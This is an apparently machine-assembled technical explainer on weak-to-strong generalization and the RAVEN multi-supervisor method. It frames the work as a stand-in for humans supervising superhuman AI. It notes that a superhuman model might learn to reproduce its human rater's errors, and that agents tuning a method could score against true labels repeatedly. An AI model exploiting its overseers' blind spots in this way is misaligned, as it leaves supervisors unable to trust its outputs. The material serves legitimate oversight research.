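# RAVEN: weak-to-strong generalization under distribution shift

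## How a weak model can train a stronger one

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023. They wanted a stand-in for the AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. RAVEN, a later method for supervision on unfamiliar data, builds on their setup.

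A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team on the premise that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. For example, if a model writes a million lines of intricate code, a human reviewer can't confidently say whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. In 2023 that was mostly a thought experiment, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests it may soon be a practical problem, since models already produce vast amounts of code.

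In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying the problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The experimenters have the true answers, which human supervisors would lack in the real problem, so they can measure how much poor supervision lowers the large model's performance.

### Three training runs and one number

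The procedure for any given task is short:

1. Take a small pretrained model, one that has learned from a large body of general data, and fine-tune it (train it further) on true labels for the task. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions, the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and it never sees a true label.
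3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model could do on the task.

For the language tasks, the weak labels were probabilities, so a label might be "70% yes" when the true answer is yes or no.

Burns and colleagues summarized the three runs in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

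A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as a student trained on true labels. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

In an image experiment from the same paper, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student used a vision model trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The experimenters froze that model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features, using AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 images as the labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, so its PGR was 41.5%.

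The experimenters also tried a smaller DINO model as the student. It reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 57.8%, higher than that of the more accurate student. PGR measures how far a student gets from its supervisor's accuracy to its own ceiling, so it is a poor guide to which of two students is the better classifier. It is also unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together, because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise.

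### What plain imitation recovered

The obvious way to train the student, called naive weak-to-strong training, is to fit it directly to one supervisor's weak labels with no correction. Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every setting, though the margins varied widely.

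On 22 language classification tasks, including sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. Larger students recovered more of it, and the largest often recovered more than 50%.

On chess puzzles, where the model has to predict the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% with supervisors not far below the student. On this task, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap from a given supervisor. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, so a student can outperform its supervisor even when training has made it worse.

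The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for safety because a reward model turns human ratings into a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that the technique would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

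Part of the trouble was an unusual kind of overfitting, in which the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels, which aren't available in the real problem.

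### The confidence loss

Naive training penalizes the student whenever its prediction departs from the weak label, including when the weak label is wrong. The most successful remedy in the 2023 paper was an extra term that pulls the student toward its own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's hardened prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the target. Hardening a prediction means rounding it to 1 if the probability is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the balance, and α = 0 gives naive training.

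The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy against a blended target, (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction. Suppose the weak label is 0.3 (probably no), the student predicts 0.8 (probably yes), the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student's prediction down towards 0.3. With blending, the student's 0.8 is above the threshold and hardens to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the prediction stays near 0.8 or rises slightly. The same arithmetic also reinforces the student's errors, so the method relies on the stronger model being right more often when the two disagree.

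Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so that the weak labels dominate while the student is still learning the task. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the examples were classified as yes, which stops the student from giving the same answer to everything. This works because they had balanced the datasets beforehand. It is practical only for classification with a few classes, and anyone using it on other data would have to estimate the balance from the weak labels.

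The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, describes the same result in terms of model generations, with GPT-4 typically performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student's predictions agreed with the truth more often than they agreed with the supervisor's answers.

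The remedy performed slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, and it failed on the chatbot preference data. Ordinary text-prediction training on the conversations, with the human preferences left out, did help on that data, adding roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR. On chess, bootstrapping helped, with each model in a chain labeling data for a slightly larger one.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, supersedes all these figures. It describes a test on chat preferences with two small open Qwen models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got a best PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel on their own ideas, then reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic reports that their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' top methods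 to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring against the true labels as often as they liked, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could do.

### Why the student can come out ahead

It isn't obvious that a weak model can train a stronger one. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero, and with unlimited data, naive training should produce such a student.

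Burns and colleagues favour elicitation as the explanation, meaning that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the labels only have to bring it out. A model that can write complicated code has presumably formed some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. Labels that are right 70% of the time would be poor for teaching that concept from scratch, but they may be good enough to indicate that the model should report this concept rather than the code's length or style.

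One of their experiments supports this fairly directly. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the large model before any fine-tuning. After the experimenters fine-tuned the model on weak labels, probes trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations.

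If a student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should fail. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Each snapshot served as a student under a supervisor of about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did not beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then the gains levelled off. This is a very clean test of the elicitation argument, but it covered only reward modelling for harmlessness and helpfulness, so the pattern might differ for mathematics or code.

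Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the argument for small two-layer networks. Pretraining gives their student a low-dimensional subspace that contains the feature it needs, but not the feature's direction within that subspace. The student learns the direction by training on the weak supervisor's outputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps this takes grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the much larger dimension of the input.

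A geometric result makes the size of the gain more concrete. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students with frozen features on tasks with a squared-error loss. Think of all the functions such a student can express as a convex set that contains the truth, or nearly so, but does not contain the supervisor's function with its errors. Fitting the weak labels amounts to finding the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and that point lies nearer to the truth than the supervisor does. Up to small error terms:

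student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the weak labels. The student improves on the weak model by at least the misfit, and in the experiments the two were almost equal.

Elicitation can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization, though. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed networks whose internal features are random, so there is no pretrained knowledge to elicit. The stronger model is just the wider one. For one idealized class of targets, the student's error still scales as the square of the teacher's. This is a toy setting, and the result does little to weaken the evidence for elicitation in language models.

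*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their predictions were less similar to the supervisor's, after correcting for chance agreement. This suggests that the supervisor sometimes contributes knowledge the student lacks. If so, accuracy is not the only thing that matters in choosing a supervisor, and a student that combined both models' knowledge could in principle exceed the strong ceiling.

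### Where the analogy is loose

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their setup and the real problem, and both could make the 2023 results look too good.

One difference between these experiments and human supervision of a superhuman model is what the experimenters called imitation saliency, or how easily the strong model can imitate its supervisor's errors. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer its human rater would give, errors included. The large models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. When the experimenters made copying trivial by writing the weak label into the prompt, almost all of the benefit of naive training disappeared.

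The other is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained something like the test questions, along with good human answers. The largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well from a prompt with five examples as after fine-tuning. Bringing out an ability that a model has seen people display is presumably easier than bringing out a superhuman one, which no person has displayed. The AlexNet experiment is a partial answer, since the DINO models had never seen a classification label and the students still recovered around half the gap. But it is only one experiment, on image recognition at a skill level that people can easily check.

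Both of these concern what the student learned before training on the weak labels. The supervisor's task is also easy, because it labels examples from the same dataset it was trained on.

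## What goes wrong when the data change

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. The weak supervisor trained on one half and then labeled the other for the student. They kept related examples, such as two candidate answers to one question, in the same half, so the supervisor never labeled a near-copy of something it had trained on. But both halves came from the same source. The chess experiments also took all their puzzles from one online collection, with 50,000 for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

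People supervising a superhuman system would not have this advantage. The labels that matter most are for problems they don't understand, so they can't work out the true answers.

### Where a shift can enter

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later has to handle. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. A weak-to-strong experiment has three datasets, so a shift can enter in more than one place:

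- The supervisor's training data, which come with true labels.
- The student's training data, which the supervisor labels.
- The test data, on which the experimenters score both models.

Suppose the task is to spot tumours in tissue slides, and the supervisor learned from one hospital's slides. If it labels slides from a new hospital, where doctors will also use the student, the weak labels will probably be less accurate, but the student trains on the kind of slide it will be used on. If the supervisor labels more slides from its own hospital instead, the labels are as accurate as before, but the student hasn't trained on any slides from the new hospital. A project could also have both problems.

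Myeongho Jeon, Maria Brbić and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss university where they designed RAVEN, report that naive weak-to-strong training fails under distribution shift.

The clearest failure is a student that is less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 55% and the strong ceiling 80%. PGR is then (55 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = −0.25. Training the large model was a waste, since the small one is more accurate. This failure would also be hard to notice, because calculating PGR requires true labels.

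### How much accuracy a shift can cost

To measure the effect of realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets from medicine, wildlife monitoring and other fields. They treat each dataset as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a single source such as one hospital or one camera:

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

P_d is the data from domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the total. A shift is a change in these shares. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training (q_d = 0), as when a model trained on data from some hospitals is used at another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but the proportions change, and performance is usually measured by the score on the worst domain. For example, a toxic-comment filter can do well on average but badly on comments that mention a particular religion.

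| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal species in photos | New camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The scores are accuracies except for the animal photos, which are scored by macro F1, a measure that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Cameras differ in lighting, angle, background and which animals appear.

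A low score on new data might only mean that the new data are harder. For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues ruled this out by training a comparison model partly on images from the later years and scoring both models on the same test set. They had no such control for the hospitals, where results also vary so much between random seeds that the WILDS website advises against developing methods on that dataset alone. The table is also weak evidence of how often shifts hurt performance, since Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops and left out others where a real shift made little difference.

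Still, a supervisor like the one in the hospital experiment would mislabel about 30% of the new hospital's slides, compared with 7% of the familiar ones. A more robust supervisor may be hard to train, since Koh and colleagues tried three methods designed for such shifts and they mostly did no better than ordinary training. The main exception was the comments dataset, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%.

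### Training on labels for unfamiliar data

A year later, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabeled data to eight of the datasets. Among other methods, they tested self-training, in which a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. The tests show what can happen when a model's guesses replace true labels on unfamiliar data. Self-training differs from weak-to-strong generalization, though, because the student is no stronger than the supervisor.

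The simplest version, called Pseudo-Label, updates the labels with every batch. On the new hospital's slides it reached 67.7%, while ordinary training without the extra slides reached 82.0%. (Both used altered copies of the images, which is why 82.0% is higher than the figure in the table.) On slides from the familiar hospitals, Pseudo-Label reached 91.3%, against 90.6% for ordinary training, so the method would have looked harmless or even slightly helpful if tested only there. The hospital dataset is noisy, but there is firmer evidence from predicting the biological activity of molecules, where Pseudo-Label lowered the score on new types of molecule from 28.3 to 19.7, with almost no variation between runs.

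Another version, Noisy Student, did better on the slides, at 86.7%. It keeps the labels fixed until a student finishes training, then produces new ones. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constant relabeling causes some of the harm. If so, the 2023 confidence loss may have the same problem, because it also trains the student towards its own current answers. It worked well on familiar language data but may not do so on unfamiliar data.

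The satellite images allow a rough PGR calculation, because Sagawa and colleagues also had the true labels for the extra images. Ordinary training scored 34.8% on the worst region, and training with all the true labels scored 58.7%. If the ordinary model counts as the supervisor, Noisy Student's 37.8% is a PGR of about 0.13, and Pseudo-Label's 33.7% is about −0.05, which is within the noise. The extra images were useful with true labels, but training on the models' own labels gave very little of that benefit. This is only weak evidence about RAVEN's setting, because a student with much better pretraining might have done more with the same labels.

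### Which mistakes a student copies

The labels' lower accuracy explains only part of this. In an appendix to the 2023 OpenAI paper, Burns and colleagues flipped just enough true labels to match a real supervisor's error rate. They chose the flips in several ways: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, where the strong ceiling model was least sure, or where it was most confidently right. The labels were equally accurate in every case, but the students' PGRs varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but quickly picked up the errors when the flips were on the longest questions.

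A smaller experiment on science questions makes the reason clearer. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of a model's internal features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor. When trained on labels with random errors at the same rate, it did much better than its labels. Burns and colleagues then combined both kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the noise was added, which means it averaged away the noise but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

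In the most extreme test, the prompt included the weak label. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

None of these experiments changed the source of the data, so applying their results to distribution shift is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Suppose a supervisor is right about 70% of a new hospital's slides. If its mistakes are random, most slides that look alike carry the right label, and the student can learn from the majority. If the supervisor instead calls nearly every darkly stained slide healthy, slides that look alike mostly share the same wrong label, and the student can learn a simple false rule from many examples. A change in staining or lighting seems more likely to cause systematic mistakes like these than random ones.

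Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned a similar intuition into a theorem. Call two examples neighbours if they are close variants, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. If a student usually gives neighbours the same answer, it can't fit a wrong label without also getting the correctly labeled neighbours wrong. For each class, and provided that the student fits the weak labels fairly well, they proved that:

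student's error ≤ α(1 − 3c/2) + disagreement + penalty

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, and disagreement is how often the student's answer differs from the weak label. The penalty grows with the share of examples on which the student gives neighbouring examples different answers. The important quantity is c, which measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples neighbours at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. The proof requires this only of groups above a certain size. A larger c lowers the bound, and the first term is negative when c exceeds 2/3.

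They tested this on film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor, a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features. For negative reviews, c was about 0.85, and the student cut the error rate from 11% to 4%. For positive reviews, c was about 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with an error rate of 35% compared with 33%. The calculated bounds, 5% and 37%, correctly guaranteed a gain only for negative reviews. The test covered one dataset and one very simple rule, and the figures are the worst of five training runs.

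The theorem allows for one limited kind of shift. Its second bound covers the reviews that the rule left unlabeled, which the student never saw in training. The student's error rates on those reviews were 16% and 29%, far better than guessing. So a student can cope with a gap between training and test data when the new examples closely resemble some of the old ones. But both bounds assume that the supervisor is wrong on less than half of each class. On unfamiliar data, a supervisor could easily break that condition for some classes, and then the theorem would not apply.

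It is harder to explain how a student could do worse than its supervisor, since copying the supervisor perfectly gives a PGR of exactly zero. The geometric argument in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* seems to rule this out, however bad the supervisor is and whatever it trained on, but only if every distance is measured on the same data. If the test data differ from the student's training data, the student can be closer to the truth than its supervisor on the training data and still be farther from it on the test data. The argument's other assumptions, such as a squared-error loss, may also not hold for a large network trained to classify.

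In classification, a student could also exaggerate its supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor labels 80% of the darkly stained tumour slides healthy, a student that learns "dark means healthy" will get all of them wrong. Following the majority label among similar examples corrects scattered errors, but it adds errors when most of the labels in a group are wrong. This could plausibly make PGR negative under distribution shift, though the experiments above don't test it directly.

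One possible defence is to discard the labels the supervisor is least sure of. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Their supervisors were typically well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. On unfamiliar data, a supervisor may be confident and wrong, which would make its confidence a poor way to filter labels.

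### From easy problems to hard ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI considered distribution shift in another appendix, where they trained models on easy examples with true labels and tested them on harder ones. They called this a classic covariate shift problem, meaning that the inputs change while the right answer to each input stays the same. Their main experiments dealt more with wrong labels. They weren't sure which problem would be more relevant to superhuman models, and asked for a more thorough study of easy-to-hard generalization.

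Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on average, and often on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. But on the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models often did well after training only on easy examples, although including harder ones generally helped.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) have since studied the question in much more detail in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the past answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six datasets, and sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels. They then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, it sometimes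 left a model worse than before. The labels were correct throughout, so a shift in difficulty can do harm even when the supervision is perfect.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly had little correlation with what the models found hard. This complicates any plan to supervise a model on easy problems and trust it on slightly harder ones, because a problem that seems only slightly harder to a person may be much harder for the model.

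In RAVEN's setting, the supervisors have to extrapolate and the student learns from whatever labels they produce, whereas in the easy-to-hard experiments the labels are right and the student has to extrapolate. Jeon, Brbić and colleagues keep OpenAI's basic analogy but drop the assumption that the supervisors were trained on the kind of data they label. They also replace the single supervisor with several, whose influence on the student depends on learned weights. A student with one supervisor has only its own prior knowledge to counter a systematic mistake. With several supervisors, disagreement can also reveal the mistake, provided they don't all make it.

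## How RAVEN learns which supervisors to trust

RAVEN weights its supervisors to give the more trustworthy ones more influence over the labels. It appears to learn these weights at the same time as the student's parameters, without true labels for the unfamiliar data, and to begin with examples on which the supervisors agree. These details are unconfirmed, so the equations below describe a simple method of the same kind, not RAVEN's own objective or algorithm.

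In an invented example, three supervisors look at a photo and assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the blended label gives the correct class 0.60. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.78, a much clearer signal. But if the third supervisor had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the blend would give 0.25 and the student would learn the wrong answer.

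### Why familiar data can't set the weights

Testing each supervisor on familiar data, where true labels exist, may not be enough to choose the weights, because models with similar accuracy there can disagree on new data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. On new outputs they often disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two such models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they made different choices more than half the time.

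Supervisors that look interchangeable on familiar data may perform differently after a shift. It is therefore useful to have several, and the weights have to come from the unfamiliar data.

### One training run

Suppose there are M supervisors. For an example x, f_m(x) is the set of class probabilities from supervisor m, and w_m is that supervisor's weight. The student's own probabilities are g_θ(x), where θ stands for its parameters. The blended label is:

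blend(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + … + w_M f_M(x), where every w_m ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1

The constraint ensures that the blend is itself a valid set of probabilities. The student minimizes the average cross-entropy between its predictions and the blend, which works out as:

L(θ, w) = w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_M L_M(θ)

L_m is the average cross-entropy between the student's predictions and supervisor m's labels, so it is low when the student and that supervisor agree. A training run then has four steps:

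1. Train the supervisors on true labels from the familiar source. They can differ in random seed, size, architecture or training data.
2. Run them on the unfamiliar examples and save their predictions.
3. Give them equal weights and train the student for a while on examples where they agree.
4. Bring in the remaining examples, and alternate between small changes to θ and small changes to the weights, each of which lowers L.

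A simple weight update multiplies each w_m by exp(−η L_m), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A supervisor gains weight when its loss is below the weighted average.

Suppose the photo has only two possible classes and the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.7. The three supervisors' losses are 0.44, 0.53 and 1.12, so the first two gain weight and the third loses weight. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.3, the losses are 1.12, 1.03 and 0.44, and the third supervisor gains weight even though it is the worst. The update depends only on which supervisors the student agrees with, so it works only if the student is usually right when the supervisors disagree.

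If the student stayed fixed, repeating this update many times would put nearly all the weight on one supervisor. A common way to prevent this is to add a penalty, τ × (w_1 log w_1 + … + w_M log w_M), which favours even weights. The best weights for a given student are then proportional to exp(−L_m/τ). With τ = 0.45 and the first set of losses above, the weights are 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11.

*Deep learning from crowds* (2017) describes an older method for human annotators that adds a network layer to learn how each annotator's labels relate to the network's own output. The layer can correct for an annotator who regularly confuses two classes, whereas a single weight can only reduce the influence of all that annotator's labels.

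### Finding good supervisors without an answer key

If supervisors make their mistakes independently, we can tell which ones are accurate from how often they agree with each other, without knowing any of the answers. Accurate supervisors often agree because they are usually right, while a poor one agrees with the others only a little more often than it would by chance.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, made this exact for yes/no questions. Code each yes as 1 and each no as −1, and let π_i be supervisor i's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on true yeses and on true noes. If errors are independent given the true answer, then for any two supervisors:

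covariance of i and j = (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²)

Here b is the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes. Suppose yes and no are equally common, so b = 0, and three supervisors have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their covariances are 0.48 for the first and second, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.12 for the second and third. Someone who knew only the three covariances could calculate 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, take the square root to get 0.8, and conclude that the first supervisor's balanced accuracy is 0.9.

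The square root could also be −0.8, so we have to assume that most supervisors do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe on familiar data but less so after a large shift.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers answering 600 questions, with balanced accuracies spread between 0.3 and 0.8. Their method ranked the most accurate classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. This held even when a third of the classifiers were colluding on answers unrelated to the truth, though the method failed when the colluding group was too large.

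In RAVEN's setting, the student also provides evidence about which supervisors to trust. If it learned a lot about the task in pretraining, correct labels should be easier for it to fit than mistaken ones. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in their single-supervisor experiments, where larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, even though training rewarded copying them.

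Goel and colleagues compared each supervisor with a version of the strong model trained on true labels. Students trained on weak labels were right on 71.9% of the test questions that only the model trained on true labels got right, and on 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right. So a student seems fairly good at rejecting a supervisor's mistakes when it has the relevant knowledge, but it often rejects correct answers that it would not have reached itself. A method that weights supervisors by their agreement with the student could therefore penalize the one supervisor that has knowledge the student lacks.

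### Starting with agreement

The order of training matters because the student and the weights influence each other. If the student starts by learning a bad supervisor's mistakes, it will agree with that supervisor more, which raises the supervisor's weight and makes the next labels worse.

Older methods that estimate the answers and the annotators' accuracies together have a similar weakness. They usually start from the majority vote and improve it in steps, but they can end at a poor solution. In Parisi and colleagues' simulations with a colluding group, some runs that started from the majority vote ended with low accuracy. Starting from the covariance ranking worked much better.

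Training first on examples where the supervisors agree is a sensible precaution. Suppose three supervisors answer yes/no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%. They therefore agree on 37% of the questions, and their shared answer is right on 93% of those. The student can learn from these mostly correct labels before it has to choose between supervisors that disagree.

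The supervisors all gave the same answer on the agreed examples, so these examples provide almost no information about which supervisor is best. RAVEN therefore has to learn the weights mainly from the disputed examples, where the student can rely only on its pretraining and what it learned from the easier cases.

### Supervisors that share a mistake

The 93% figure assumes that supervisors make errors independently, but language models' errors are often far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models from different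 developers. Choosing supervisors from different companies is therefore not enough to make their errors independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how this affects agreement. Nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%.

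Kohli summarized the loss with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

No choice of weights can fix a mistake that every supervisor makes. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so if three supervisors give the correct class 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the average cannot exceed 0.2. Only the student's own knowledge could help, through a method like the 2023 confidence loss. Starting with examples the supervisors agree on could make the problem worse, because the student would learn their shared mistakes first.

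Weighting can help more when only some of the supervisors share the mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges choosing the better of two replies. The majority got 319 pairs wrong, and removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of them. This is an upper limit on the benefit, since it doesn't subtract any pairs that the majority got right before the removal and wrong after it, and finding the group required true labels.

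Kohli's results are more discouraging. Weighting the nine judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a standard method that estimates reliability without true labels lowered it to 70.7%. But the judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so weights proportional to accuracy were nearly equal. Weak supervisors on unfamiliar data may differ much more, and learned weights can favour the better ones more strongly. On another dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, so good weights could have improved the panel's accuracy considerably.

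### Supervisors that are easy to imitate

Even if the supervisors make different mistakes, joint learning may choose the wrong supervisor, because the loss L_m measures how well the student can predict supervisor m's labels, not how often those labels are correct.

Suppose two supervisors sort tissue slides into healthy and cancerous, and give every answer with full confidence. The first is wrong on a random 25% of slides. The second is wrong on the 30% that are darkly stained and right on the rest. A student can learn the second supervisor's rule, including its mistake on dark slides, and bring its loss close to zero. It can't predict the first supervisor's random errors, so its loss against that supervisor's labels can't fall below about 0.56 on new slides. The simple objective above is therefore lowest when the second supervisor has all the weight, even though it is less accurate. A supervisor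 that called every slide healthy would be even easier to imitate.

This is a serious objection to choosing weights by training loss alone. A large η or a long training run makes the problem worse, because the student has more opportunity to learn the staining rule while the weights are shifting. Slower weight updates, a penalty for uneven weights and early stopping reduce the risk, but none tests whether a label is correct. The method still relies on pretraining to make the true pattern easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistake.

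A small set of true labels from the unfamiliar source would be a more direct check. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose among four ways of combining judges. The estimated gain was 0.12 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. On eight fact-checking datasets, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. Detecting a badly wrong supervisor may be easier than finding the best combination, but people supervising a superhuman system may not have even 100 trusted labels.

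### From classes to preferences

A preference label says which of two responses to a prompt is better, so RAVEN can treat it as a two-class classification label. If three supervisors estimate the probability that response A is better as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the earlier weights again produce a blended label of 0.78.

The student needs a way to turn its judgement of each response into a probability. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score, or reward:

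probability that A is better than B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If d is the difference between the two rewards and p is the blended probability that A is better, the student's loss is:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

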